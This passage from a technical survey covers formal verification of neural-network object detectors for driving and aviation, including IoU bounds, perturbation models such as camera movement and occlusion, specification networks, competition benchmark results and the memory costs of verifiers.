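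The same calculation shows why small objects are hard to verify. For a square true box with side s and edges that can each move by up to d, the lowest IoU is (1 − 2d/s)², as long as 2d is less than s. Moving the edges by one pixel can reduce the IoU to 0.96 for a 100 × 100 box, 0.64 for a 10 × 10 box, and 0.36 for a 5 × 5 box. At τ = 0.5, each edge can move by about 15% of the side length. A pedestrian far down the road may be only a few pixels wide, so even small errors in the predicted edges can push the IoU below the threshold.

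### The same example with the added layers

Removing the division does not by itself solve the problem of the plain version. In the example, ordinary intervals give z ≥ 64 − 0.5 · 180 = −26, although the true minimum of z is 14. Linear bound propagation does better because it keeps track of how the areas depend on the same edges. One possible calculation for τ = 0.5 is:

1. Start from z = 1.5 · A_I − 0.5 · A_d − 50.
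2. Replace the products with linear limits that hold in these ranges: A_I ≥ 8w_I + 8h_I − 64 and A_d ≤ 8w_d + 12h_d − 96.
3. Replace the maximum and minimum operations in the same way, which gives w_I ≥ 4 + w_d/2 and h_I ≥ 4 + h_d/2.
4. Insert these into z. The terms with h_d cancel, and z ≥ 2w_d − 2 remains.
5. Since w_d is at least 8, z is at least 14.

This proves the property without splitting, and the limit is exact. A verifier's lines will not always fit this well, and in a real query the verifier also has to bound the network that produces the edges.

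The added layers also have the advantage of connecting the IoU to the image. The method of Cohen and colleagues is optimal only for the four ranges it receives, which don't show whether edges move together. If a change in brightness can only shift the whole box to the right by up to 1, the real minimum IoU is 90/110, or about 0.82. Separate ranges for the edges cannot express this restriction, so they also allow a box that shrinks. With the IoU inside the network, a verifier can use such connections, split the query where its bounds are too loose and search for a counterexample image, which a function that only calculates limits from four ranges cannot produce.

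### Checking the position and the label together

A proof against misclassification must show that the box is in the right place and that the label is correct. Elboher and colleagues give the verifier these two conditions as separate queries. This is equivalent to checking them together, because both conditions must hold for every image, so a counterexample to either query is also a counterexample to the combined property. As the first section explained, the requirement that at least one of several boxes finds an object cannot be split this way.

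Their algorithm runs both queries with a short time limit. The combined verdict is "safe" if both return "safe" and "unsafe" if either returns "unsafe". Otherwise the algorithm doubles the limit and starts again. Suppose the position query takes an hour, while the label query finds a counterexample after 15 seconds. With an initial limit of 10 seconds, both queries time out in the first round. In the second, the position query times out after 20 seconds, and the label query then finds its counterexample after 15. This takes 55 seconds in total instead of more than an hour.

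An improved version applies the two cheaper stages of alpha-beta-CROWN to both conditions before it begins the rounds with increasing time limits.

### Experiments on digits and runways

Cohen and colleagues tested their two IoU functions on two small networks. One locates a handwritten digit on a black background of 90 by 90 pixels. The other locates a runway in colour images of 256 by 256 pixels from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches. Each network has two or three convolutional layers followed by two or three fully connected layers, and outputs only the four coordinates of one box. The tests used 40 images from each dataset, and all the runway images were synthetic views of one airport in clear weather.

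For the runway network, the choice of IoU function made a large difference. The following table gives the share of boxes for which the method proved an IoU of at least 0.5, using CROWN to calculate the ranges of the edges:

| Change to the image | Plain version | Optimal version |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 0.0004 per pixel | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise of up to 0.0006 per pixel | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise of up to 0.0008 per pixel | 0.0% | 27.8% |
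| Brightness change of up to 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness change of up to 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The ranges of the edges mattered just as much. With CROWN-IBP, which needs less computation and uses intervals for the hidden layers, the share proved for noise of 0.0004 fell from 97.2% to 8.3%, even with the optimal IoU function. With plain intervals throughout the network, the property could not be proved for any box with either function. Calculating the IoU took negligible time compared with bounding the network.

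These noise levels are very low. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is common, 0.0004 is about a tenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The optimal function solves the geometric part of the problem, but the proofs are still limited by how much the ranges widen as they pass through the network.

Cohen and colleagues also tested images taken along an aircraft's approach and found the weakest results far from the runway. For a brightness change of 0.002, the lower limit on the IoU dropped to 0.34 on one image. They conclude that the network is unstable at long distances. A low limit does not prove this, but it is consistent with the sensitivity of small boxes.

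### Comparing the two methods

Elboher and colleagues trained networks of the same general design and added a second output for the object's class. They used the same kind of digit images (MNIST-OD), runway images from LARD, and German traffic sign images from GTSRB. Each GTSRB image shows one sign, so the network does not have to find it in a street scene.

| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Parameters | Correct labels | Mean IoU |
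|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-OD | 90 × 90 | 10 | about 2 million | 98.4% | 0.864 |
| LARD | 224 × 224 | 1 | about 17 million | – | 0.52 |
| GTSRB | 64 × 64 | 43 | about 2 million | 83.2% | 0.732 |

The main experiment tested the first 100 images of each dataset at 17 perturbation sizes (ε), for a total of 1,700 queries per dataset. As expected, the verifier proved more properties as ε became smaller. For the five smallest and five largest values of ε, an average proof took 0.011 seconds and an average counterexample 0.0052 seconds. These averages cover only the easier queries, because they exclude those that exceeded the five-minute limit (less than 12% of the total).

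A second experiment compared the complete method with several versions of the method by Cohen and colleagues:

| Method | MNIST-OD: safe / unsafe / unknown | LARD: safe / unsafe / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IoU bounds | 102 / 0 / 578 | 61 / 0 / 659 |
| Optimal IoU bounds | 182 / 0 / 498 | 90 / 0 / 630 |
| CROWN-IBP with plain IoU bounds | 207 / 0 / 473 | 235 / 0 / 485 |
| CROWN-IBP with optimal IoU bounds | 240 / 0 / 440 | 263 / 0 / 457 |
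| Added layers with alpha-beta-CROWN | 183 / 240 / 257 | 135 / 259 / 286 |

On MNIST-OD, the complete method solved 423 queries, compared with 240 for the best alternative. Elboher and colleagues describe this as an increase of about 70%. But the complete method proved only 183 properties, 57 fewer than the alternative. It solved more queries overall only because it also found 240 counterexamples, which the other methods cannot do by design. It was also much slower, averaging 2.73 seconds per query compared with 0.011 seconds.

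The numbers for LARD are inconsistent. Elboher and colleagues report in the text that their method solved 434 queries, but the safe and unsafe verdicts in their table add up to 394. The row for their method contains 680 queries, while the other rows contain 720. Since 434 solved and 286 unknown queries would also make 720, the table appears to be missing 40 solved queries. Their method solved 65% more queries than the best alternative if the number in the text is used, and 50% more if the number in the table is used. Even if all 40 missing queries were proofs, the complete method would have proved 175 properties, compared with 263 for the alternative.

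With unlimited time, a complete verifier would also prove all of these. Here alpha-beta-CROWN had only five minutes and had to approximate the minimum, maximum and product operations that the specialised function handles exactly, which probably explains at least part of the difference. In *IoUCert*, Brückner, Mercado and colleagues (2026) likewise criticise an encoding of the IoU as a network layer for its loose bounds on such operations.

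The comparison also leaves out the strongest version of the competing method, CROWN without intervals, which Elboher and colleagues report they could not run for the perturbation sizes they tested. In the earlier experiment, that version proved 97.2% of the runway boxes, while CROWN-IBP proved 8.3%.

Combining the methods makes more sense for an automated pipeline than choosing one. On MNIST-OD, the fast method proved 240 of the 680 queries, and the complete method found counterexamples for 240. If both tools worked correctly, these are different queries, because a query with a counterexample can't be proved. Running the fast method first and passing the undecided queries to the complete one would therefore have settled at least 480.

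### How much depends on the threshold

The choice of τ can change the verdict without any change to the network or the images. Elboher and colleagues repeated the misdetection queries for 100 traffic signs with three thresholds:

| Threshold τ | Counterexamples at ε = 0.01 | Proofs at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 28 | 84 |
| 0.7 | 58 | 55 |

At an ε of 0.0001 the images hardly change, so the 45 signs without a proof at τ = 0.7 probably reflect the network's limited accuracy more than a lack of robustness. Its mean IoU is 0.732, so many of its boxes are likely near or below 0.7 before any change. The runway network has a mean IoU of only 0.52. If some of its boxes had an IoU below 0.5 before any change, those images count as counterexamples at every perturbation size. A robustness report should therefore separate objects the detector already misses from those it misses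 only after a change.

A higher IoU is not necessarily safer, either. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) argues that, under certain assumptions about the software that plans the vehicle's movements, IoU has no direct correlation with safety. For pedestrians, it proposes a different condition: the predicted box must contain the whole true box. In the worked example, the 8 by 8 box passes at τ = 0.5 with an IoU of 0.64, but it leaves out a strip of the pedestrian on every side. A 16 by 16 box around the same pedestrian contains the whole person but fails with an IoU of 0.39.

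Containment is also easier to verify. It consists of four comparisons, one for each edge, and involves no products or divisions:

x_d < x_g, y_d < y_g, x_d + w_d > x_g + w_g, and y_d + h_d > y_g + h_g

A verifier can prove these one at a time. The condition is not enough on its own, because a box around the entire image would satisfy it for every pedestrian. Limiting how far each edge may lie outside the true box would exclude such boxes, and these limits are also linear. Researchers who verify detectors have still mostly used IoU, the standard measure of detection accuracy.

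### From one predicted box to many candidates

The networks in these experiments always output exactly one box. They cannot miss an object entirely, as a road detector does when the confidence of every suitable candidate falls below the threshold, so the only possible misdetection is a badly placed box. They also cannot correctly report that a scene is empty. The experiments therefore test the geometry of detection but not the selection of boxes, which every detector with many candidates performs.

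Brückner and colleagues extend the approach to anchor-based detectors, such as SSD and several versions of YOLO. These networks start from a fixed set of template boxes, called anchors, and predict how much to move and resize each one. The verifier obtains ranges for these adjustments. Each adjustment affects only one of four values (the box's two centre coordinates, width and height), so the method can convert the adjustment ranges into exact ranges for those values.

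Converting the ranges for the centre, width and height into separate ranges for the edges would lose information. Suppose the true box is again 10 by 10, the predicted centre can move by up to 1 in each direction, and the width and height can vary between 8 and 12. Each edge can then move by up to 2, so the edge ranges allow a box of 6 by 6 with an IoU of 0.36. But no such box is possible, because the width and height are at least 8. The true minimum is 0.64. Brückner and colleagues calculate the minimum IoU directly by checking at most 169 combinations of critical edge positions.

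Their method also covers the choice among candidate boxes, treating NMS on an image with one object as selecting the box with the highest confidence. Confidence scores vary over the perturbation set, so the verifier keeps every box that could have the highest one. If one box has a confidence between 0.5 and 0.9 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, it keeps both. It returns "safe" only if every remaining box has a sufficient IoU, the correct class and a high enough class score. Otherwise it can split the query into parts to find out which box has the highest confidence in each. The method therefore covers the failure from the first section in which NMS keeps the worse box, which the YOLO benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* does not.

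In tests on an SSD network under changes in brightness, the tighter IoU bounds narrowed the gap between the upper and lower limits by more than half compared with the bounds of Cohen and colleagues. When the older bounds were very loose, the tighter ones made over 95% of the further splits unnecessary. But they also took longer to calculate, and Brückner and colleagues found that overall performance was similar with either set of bounds.

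The restriction to a single object remains. Brückner and colleagues leave images with several objects, and the interactions between their boxes in NMS, to future work. They report that two other methods from 2025, one by Chowdhury and colleagues and one by Nirala and Sarkar, were tested only on highly simplified detectors. Lébé and colleagues note that a guarantee for a detector has to cover the class, the position, the matching of boxes to objects, and the post-processing. If the image contains two cars, each must be found by some box. A verifier can check each car in a separate query, but NMS may discard a good box for one car because it overlaps too much with a box for the other. Liu and colleagues verify NMS, but only within output ranges that they estimate from samples.

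## How are realistic changes to a road scene described to a verifier?

The formulas in the previous section define what the detector has to output. A query also needs the set C of images for which this must hold. In most of the experiments so far, C allowed every pixel to change by up to ε.

### Every pixel free to change by ε

A script can generate this set from just an image and one number, ε. For each pixel value x₀, it writes a lower limit of x₀ − ε and an upper limit of x₀ + ε, a format that every competition tool can read. The traffic-sign benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe was generated this way. Its creators drew three random images for each of three networks and combined each image with five values of ε, which gave 45 queries.

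The set is a poor model of most changes to a road scene. Rain streaks change a few pixels by a lot, and glare washes out one region of the image. A parked van hides the lower half of a pedestrian. If the camera tilts, the whole picture shifts, and a pixel at the edge of a white sign can turn dark. In all these cases some pixels change by a large part of the brightness range, and the set includes the changed image only if ε is at least as large as the largest change. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.5, the set also contains a uniformly grey image with no objects in it, so the property is false for any sensible detector. If ε is only one or two brightness steps, the set contains hardly any of these changes.

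*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about camera movement. A large enough ε might cover the shifted images, but it would also cover so many others that the resulting bounds could not prove anything.

Better descriptions use far fewer free parameters. For example, turning a camera to the side takes one parameter, the angle, which determines how every pixel changes. But the relationship between the angle and the pixels is hard to express in a form that a verifier can bound.

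### Camera movement over flat surfaces

When a camera photographs a flat surface from two positions, a fixed rule connects the two images. This rule is a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix H that converts a position (u₀, v₀) in the first image into a position (u, v) in the second:

u = (H₁₁u₀ + H₁₂v₀ + H₁₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃)

v = (H₂₁u₀ + H₂₂v₀ + H₂₃) / (H₃₁u₀ + H₃₂v₀ + H₃₃)

The division produces perspective, which simple rotation, scaling and shearing of an image cannot reproduce. The matrix itself follows from the movement:

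H = K(R − t·nᵀ/d)K⁻¹

K contains the camera's focal length and image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and shift, and n and d give the direction and distance of the surface. Durand and colleagues assume that the lens distortion is known and that nothing moves in front of the surface as the viewpoint changes. These assumptions hold reasonably well for traffic signs and road markings but not for pedestrians.

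If the camera only turns, however, t is zero and the formula shrinks to H = KRK⁻¹. The surface drops out, so the rule is valid for scenes of any shape. For a sideways turn by an angle ψ, the pixel in column u takes its colour from this column of the original image:

u₀ = x_c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − x_c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − x_c) sin ψ)

where f is the focal length in pixels and x_c the centre column. With f = 1,000, a turn of 1° moves the middle of the picture by about 17 pixels.

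For a detector, the true box moves too, which is a complication that classifiers do not have. For example, if a car is 100 pixels wide and near the middle of the image, a turn of 2° moves it by about 35 pixels. A detector that follows the car perfectly then returns a box whose IoU with the old true box is only 0.48, which would count as a misdetection at a threshold of 0.5. The script therefore has to move the true box with the same homography, and the property has to refer to the angle.

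### The Lipschitz method

The value of a single pixel, as a function of the angle, is an irregular curve. It may start on the dark road, cross the white edge of a sign and end on grey sky. A verifier needs straight lines below and above this curve. Durand and colleagues adapt a procedure that Batten and colleagues published in 2024 for rotation, scaling and similar changes. For the lower limit, it works roughly as follows:

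1. Divide the range of angles into parts (two in their implementation) and calculate the pixel's value at a number of sample angles in each.
2. Fit a line below the samples in each part, as close to them as possible. The higher of the two lines is the provisional lower limit. Between the samples the curve may still dip below it, so the limit isn't sound yet.
3. Use the derivative of the homography to calculate a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which the gap between line and curve can change.
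4. Use L to limit how far the line can rise above the curve anywhere. Split the range of angles further wherever this limit is too loose.
5. Lower the line by the largest possible violation. It is now sound.

Suppose an interval is 0.1° wide, L is 0.4 per degree, and the line lies above the curve by 0.01 at one end and 0.02 at the other. The violation inside the interval can't exceed the average of the two values plus half of L times the width, which is 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.035. Halving the interval halves the second term. The procedure stops once it has determined the largest violation to within a chosen tolerance, which was 0.01 in the experiments.

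It then repeats the calculation for the upper limit and for every pixel. The verifier receives the angle as an input, and each pixel must lie between limits that depend on the angle. Durand and colleagues used VENUS, a mixed-integer verifier that they modified to accept such limits.

Durand and colleagues tested image classifiers from the competition on 100 images per dataset. For sideways turns of up to 5°, they proved robustness for 25% of the handwritten digits and 7% of the CIFAR-10 photographs. The figure for German traffic signs was 0% for all three rotations and all three directions of movement. This is probably due in part to the networks themselves. Durand and colleagues note that the traffic-sign networks were already known to fail under ordinary pixel changes, and replacing the black borders of the shifted images with mirrored content made no difference. But 178 of the traffic-sign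 queries also timed out. A failed proof also doesn't always mean that the network would misclassify the image from a real camera position, because at any given angle each pixel can still vary slightly on its own between its two limits.

Larger movements are much harder to verify. On the digits, the share of images proved robust fell from 76% for turns of up to 1° to zero for turns of up to 10°. A separate test used a network that decides whether a runway is visible and that had no robustness training. In that test, 16% of the images passed for shifts of 10 cm and 1% for turns of 1°.

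### Camera movement through a scanned scene

When a camera moves past objects at different distances, near objects shift more than far ones and hide different parts of the background. A single homography cannot represent this. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP instead uses a dense three-dimensional scan of indoor rooms. Ladner and colleagues describe software that projects the scan into the image for camera positions within a small radius and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel. The verifier uses these values as input bounds in place of x₀ − ε and x₀ + ε.

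Any competition tool can handle the result because it consists of ordinary ranges. However, the ranges do not record which pixel values belong to the same camera position, so the set includes images in which one pixel has the colour from the far left of the movement and its neighbour has the colour from the far right.

The radii are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025°. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used above, a 0.00025° rotation would shift the picture by less than a hundredth of a pixel. The images measure 32 by 56 pixels, and the networks only classify objects into 20 types. A car's camera shakes by far more than these radii on a rough road, so for that case the benchmark mainly shows how to set up the problem.

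### Partly hidden objects

To describe an obstruction, a script can paste an object into the image and let the verifier consider every mixture of the original and the altered version. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, define the set as

X = ω₀X₀ + ω₁X₁ + … + ωₙXₙ, where no weight ω is negative and all of them add up to 1

X₀ is the original image, and X₁ to Xₙ are versions with one pasted object each. The set of all weighted averages of these images is called their convex hull. With four altered versions, only four weights can vary freely, whereas a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. The same construction covers lighting, because the hull of a slightly darkened and a slightly brightened copy contains the brightness levels in between. Luo and Liu tested changes of one and two brightness steps.

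Luo and Liu's network finds keypoints, which are fixed landmarks on an object, here 23 points on a parked aircraft. Software then calculates the aircraft's position relative to the camera from all the points. Earlier work set a separate limit for each point, which can be needlessly strict. Suppose the position is accurate enough as long as the errors of two points add up to between −4 and 4 pixels. To guarantee this, separate limits must keep each error between, say, −2 and 2, which rules out errors of 3 and −3 even though they cancel out. Luo and Liu instead state one condition on all the errors and use a mixed-integer solver to search for a violation within the network's calculated output range. If the solver finds none, the property holds. If it finds one, the verdict is "unknown", because the calculated range is wider than the true one.

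The table below shows the results when the pasted airport workers, vehicles and similar objects overlapped the aircraft. A tolerance of 1 sets the error limits at 10° in rotation and 4 to 20 metres in distance, depending on the direction. Smaller tolerances reduce these limits in proportion. The "sampling" column gives the share of images for which all 100 random mixtures passed.

| Altered versions | Tolerance | Sampling | Proved, joint condition | Proved, separate limits |
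|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 95.4% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 96.3% | 64.2% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 76.3% | 6.2% | 0% |
| 4 | 1.0 | 100% | 51.6% | 31.0% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 100% | 46.8% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 89.0% | 20.9% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 67.9% | 1.9% | 0% |

When the objects only covered background, the joint method proved at least 97% at a tolerance of 1, no matter how many versions the set contained. The extra proofs take time, and with four overlapping versions and a tolerance of 1, the joint method averaged 231 seconds per image, compared with 66 for separate limits.

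These rates are weaker evidence about occlusion than they seem. A mixture with equal weights shows a half-transparent worker, which no camera records. If one version has a worker on the left and another has the same worker on the right, the set contains images with faint copies in both places but none with a solid worker in the middle. A proof therefore covers the chosen positions and many semi-transparent blends. To cover a pedestrian who walks behind a parked car, a script would have to generate many such sets, and there would still be gaps between them.

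### A generative network in front of the detector

Rain has no simple formula, and pasting objects into an image doesn't produce it. A generative network can learn such a change from examples. It takes a few numbers z, sometimes together with an original image, and outputs a new image G(z). If an engineer connects it to the network under test, the verifier treats both as one large network and proves

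for all z in a given range: h(G(z)) > 0

The distribution-shift benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a generator that takes a handwritten digit and a short numerical code for a type of distortion. A classifier has to recognise every image that the generator can produce from codes close to an average code, which another network calculates. The distortion is shearing, which slants the digit and can also be described by a formula. The benchmark therefore demonstrates the technique but does not show whether it would work for weather.

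Two other benchmarks are closer to traffic. In one, the generator takes a distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance ahead of the camera. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the distance given to the generator. The other benchmark connects a generator to the steering network of a taxiing aircraft. This generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the environment, so a query covers a range of positions on the taxiway rather than one photograph.

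Splitting the input ranges becomes practical with only four or five inputs, but the generator's extra layers loosen the bounds. The images in the vehicle benchmark are at most 64 by 64 pixels.

### No formula defines a pedestrian

A manufacturer wants to prove that the detector reports a pedestrian whenever there is one, but nobody can write a formula for the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Such a formula would itself be a detector, making the neural network unnecessary. Several research groups have therefore used a second trained network in place of the formula.

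Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, worked with a network that the carmaker Audi developed. It takes a camera image and outputs the next point and direction for the car to follow, rather than boxes around objects, and serves as a standby for the main system. One desired property was that the network never outputs a direction far to the left when the road bends right.

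A small classifier trained on labelled images, called an input property characteriser, defines "the road bends to the right". It reads the values in one of the last layers of the Audi network instead of the image. The steering output is computed from the same values, so the verifier can ignore everything before that layer. The verifier only has to show that no combination of values makes the characteriser output "yes" and the steering output point far left.

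In a simplified example, a layer has two values, p and q, and the steering output is p − q, with positive numbers to the right. The characteriser answers "yes", meaning the road bends right, when p is at least 0.6. If q can be any number, the output can be too. But if p and q stayed between 0 and 1 on all the training images, and we assume they always will, the output is at least 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 whenever the characteriser answers "yes". If "far left" means less than −0.5, the property "never far left when the road bends right" then holds. The property "never straight ahead when the road bends right" doesn't hold, because p and q could both be 0.8, which gives an output of 0.

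Cheng and colleagues assumed that each unit's value stays within the range seen in training, rather than proving this by analysing the earlier layers. They could have calculated guaranteed ranges from all possible images, but these include pure noise, and experts dismissed the resulting counterexamples as irrelevant. Instead, they recorded the smallest and largest value of each unit on images from a section of the A9 motorway in Germany. Where this was too loose, they also recorded the differences between neighbouring units. A monitor in the car then has to raise a warning whenever a value leaves its recorded range. In this pattern, which engineers call assume-guarantee reasoning, the proof holds as long as the monitored assumption does.

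As in the simplified case, the results were mixed. Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests far left on a right-hand bend, but could not prove that it never suggests going straight. They suspect that the network itself is the cause. For other properties, such as vehicles in the neighbouring lane, the characteriser was hardly better than chance. They attribute this to the last layers of a network discarding information that its output does not need.

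If a detector misses a pedestrian, its last layers may contain no information about that person. A characteriser that reads those layers would then output "no pedestrian", and the proof would leave out the images on which the detector fails.

### A specification network with its own view of the image

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this by running the second network on the image itself. If f is the driving network and g a network that recognises stop signs, the property is

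for all images x: if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

They call g a specification network. Their tool translates both networks and the property into one set of constraints and passes it to Marabou, which they had to modify only slightly. A third kind of network, an autoencoder, can exclude unrealistic images. It learns to compress and reproduce its training images, and usually reproduces unfamiliar ones badly. The property then applies only to images it reproduces with a small error. On handwritten digits, counterexamples looked like random noise without this restriction and much more like digits with it.

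The experiments were very small. The traffic-sign images had 16 by 16 pixels, and the networks had three hidden layers, with 12 units per layer in the tested networks and 5 in the specification networks. For ten types of sign, the tool proved that whenever the specification network recognises the sign, the tested network does too. On the digits, the same property failed in every case that finished. Xie and colleagues attribute the success on traffic signs to the low resolution. The property is also trivially true if the specification network never recognises the sign, so a pipeline should check that it recognises the sign in labelled images.

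Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, apply a related idea to full-size object detectors, but use "verification" in a weaker sense. They leave the detector unchanged and attach small models to one of its middle layers, each trained to mark where a concept such as "arm" or "eye" appears in the image. With these concept embeddings, they can check rules like "limbs and heads belong to a person". Each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In one version, the rule "if a, then b" has the value min(1, 1 − a + b). If the score for an arm is 0.9 and the detector's score for a person at the same place is 0.2, the rule has a value of 0.3. A low value suggests that the detector has missed a person.

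The check needs little computation and can run in the car. Schwalbe and colleagues report that one rule exposed a substantial proportion of detection errors. But the check scores one image at a time and proves nothing about images it hasn't processed.

### The proof now depends on another unverified network

The second network is also unverified. If the stop-sign network is wrong, a proof about "all images with a stop sign" is actually about all images that this network accepts. Similarly, if a generator has never learned what heavy rain looks like, a proof about heavy rain is actually about whatever images the generator produces.

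Cheng and colleagues accept this and weaken the claim. Of the four combinations of true condition and characteriser output, only one is harmful. In that case, the road bends right but the characteriser outputs "no", so the proof does not cover the image. If this happens for a share γ of images, the guarantee holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also behaves safely on the training images. Engineers can estimate γ from labelled data, which gives a statistical guarantee that relies partly on a formal proof.

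Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different design, to make shared mistakes less likely. They also suggest that researchers and companies could publish such networks for general use, or that regulators and inspection bodies like Germany's TÜV could supply them as a reference. Many people would then have a reason to examine the same network, as they do with a common test dataset. The network still wouldn't be a definition, because two networks trained on different photographs can both miss a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

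A bad concept model is less serious in the work of Schwalbe and colleagues, because it causes a missed or false alarm rather than a false proof. Their main precaution is to calibrate the scores so that they can serve as meaningful degrees of truth.

The replies are reasonable, but they don't provide what a formal definition would have. Missed objects are a worse problem than false "yes" answers. A false "yes" leads to a counterexample that a person can look at and reject, but nothing in the verdict shows that an object was missed.

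### What a script can take from a labelled dataset

Detection datasets contain images, boxes and class labels. That is enough to generate some of these descriptions and only a starting point for others.

| Description | What software can generate | What an engineer has to supply or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes up to ε | Ranges for every pixel of every image | The value of ε, which corresponds to no physical quantity |
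| Homography | Pixel limits and moved boxes, given the camera data | Focal length, range of movement, position of flat surfaces, whether the scene is flat enough |
| Scanned scene | Projected images and pixel ranges | The scan itself, since photographs with boxes are not enough |
| Pasted objects | Altered images, with a chosen overlap with the true box | Which objects and positions are realistic, and how much of a pedestrian may be hidden before a miss is acceptable |
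| Generative network | Queries, once the generator exists | Examples of the change, the range of z, and whether the generated images look real |
| Characteriser with monitor | Training and recorded ranges, if labels for the property exist | The property, extra labels such as the direction of the road, and the car's response to a warning |
| Specification network | Training from existing class labels | Independent data, a different design and an acceptable rate of missed objects |
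| Concept embeddings | Scores for every image | The rules, and labels for parts such as arms and heads |

Even the camera data can be missing. Durand and colleagues had to estimate a focal length that gave plausible movements for their tests on digits, photographs and traffic signs. A carmaker knows its cameras' focal length, but someone still has to measure how far the cameras tilt when the car brakes or carries a heavy load.

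## How large a detector can verifiers handle?

The experiments on digits, runways and traffic signs used networks that output a single box. VNN-COMP also tests verifiers on a detector with hundreds of candidate boxes, but that detector is far smaller than the ones in cars.

### The YOLO benchmark

The team that develops alpha-beta-CROWN built this benchmark from YOLOv2, replacing the backbone, the layers that extract features from the image, with a much smaller network. The detector takes a colour image of 52 by 52 pixels and outputs 25 numbers for each of 845 candidate boxes: four for position and size, one for confidence and 20 for class scores. The team trained it on adversarially altered images and added an ℓ1 penalty, which usually pushes many weights towards zero.

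The property requires that, for every image in the perturbation set, at least one box still predicts the same object with confidence above a threshold. It applies to the raw output, so it does not involve NMS.

Such small images leave out much of what matters on a road. The car from the first section, 100 pixels wide in a 640-pixel image, would be 8 pixels wide at this size. A pedestrian 20 pixels wide would shrink to less than 2 pixels.

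Ladner and colleagues report the 2026 results for 72 queries, with an average time limit of five minutes:

| Tool | Queries proved | Time for most proofs |
|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 66 | about 2 seconds |
| NeuralSAT | 64 | about 3 seconds |
| Vibecheck | 64 | 20 to 150 seconds |
| PyRAT | 50 | about 2 seconds |
| SuperSimple | 8 | about 2 minutes |

No tool found a counterexample, and none could settle the last six queries within the time limit. Most queries took alpha-beta-CROWN about two seconds, and the slower ones it settled typically took four to seven. Difficulty rises abruptly after that, so a somewhat longer limit would probably not have settled many more.

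SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, without branch and bound. It completed eight proofs on a machine without a GPU, so it is unclear whether the other queries need branch and bound or only faster hardware.

The 66 proofs are an achievement for a network with 845 candidate boxes. It is unclear how useful the detector is, because the competition report doesn't give the detector's accuracy or the size of the pixel changes. The report's overview lists between 1 and 308 inputs for this benchmark, which cannot be right for an image with 8,112 colour values. The same range appears in the row for an unrelated benchmark, so it is probably a copying error.

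### Two more benchmarks, one with full-size inputs

The 2026 competition included another YOLO benchmark, CCTSDB-YOLO, named after a Chinese dataset for traffic-sign detection. Four tools solved all 39 queries, proving 11 and finding counterexamples for 28. The benchmark's networks have about 100,000 parameters, and only two input values can vary, so splitting the input ranges is practical.

A benchmark from the aerospace company Collins has 1.2 million inputs, as many as a colour image of 640 by 640 pixels. Four tools solved all six queries, but every verdict was "unsafe". These results show that attacks work at this size, but provide no evidence that any tool could prove a true property of the same network. An attack only has to run the network and calculate gradients, much as training does. It is unclear what the counterexamples would mean in practice, because the organisers had not received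 a description of this benchmark when they published their report.

### Where the memory goes

Liu and colleagues estimate more than 5,000 gigabytes for a 640 by 640 input but don't show a derivation. A simple calculation gives a similar number.

Running a network requires little memory, because the computer stores one number per unit and can discard most of these numbers once it has computed the next layer. Interval bound propagation stores two numbers per unit, so it would also fit on an ordinary GPU. The estimate must therefore refer to methods that track how values depend on each other.

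To bound a hidden unit, linear bound propagation needs a row of coefficients that describes how the unit depends on every value in an earlier layer. Bounding a whole layer takes one row for each unit. Suppose both layers have as many values as a 640 by 640 colour image, which has 1,228,800. The table of coefficients then has 1,228,800 rows and as many columns, or about 1.5 trillion entries. At four bytes each, they take up about 6,000 gigabytes.

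The size of this table grows with the square of the number of inputs:

| Image size | Colour values | One full table of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 52 × 52 | 8,112 | 0.26 GB |
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 0.6 GB |
| 160 × 160 | 76,800 | 24 GB |
| 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 91 GB |
| 640 × 640 | 1,228,800 | 6,040 GB |

Most tools in the 2026 competition ran on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. A single full table for a 160 by 160 image would fill that memory before the verifier stored anything else.

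Verifiers have several ways to avoid storing the full table:

- In a convolutional layer, each unit depends on only a small window of the image. With a 3 by 3 window and three colours, 27 coefficients are enough for a unit in the first layer. The developers of the verifier nnenum used this kind of saving to reduce its memory use in 2026. But units in deeper layers depend on larger parts of the image, so the saving shrinks from layer to layer.
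- A verifier can calculate cheap intervals first and reserve the linear bounds for units that might be unstable. This helps most when the perturbation set is small.
- It can also process the table in portions. For the road image, this would take about 250 portions of 24 gigabytes for one layer, and each takes time.

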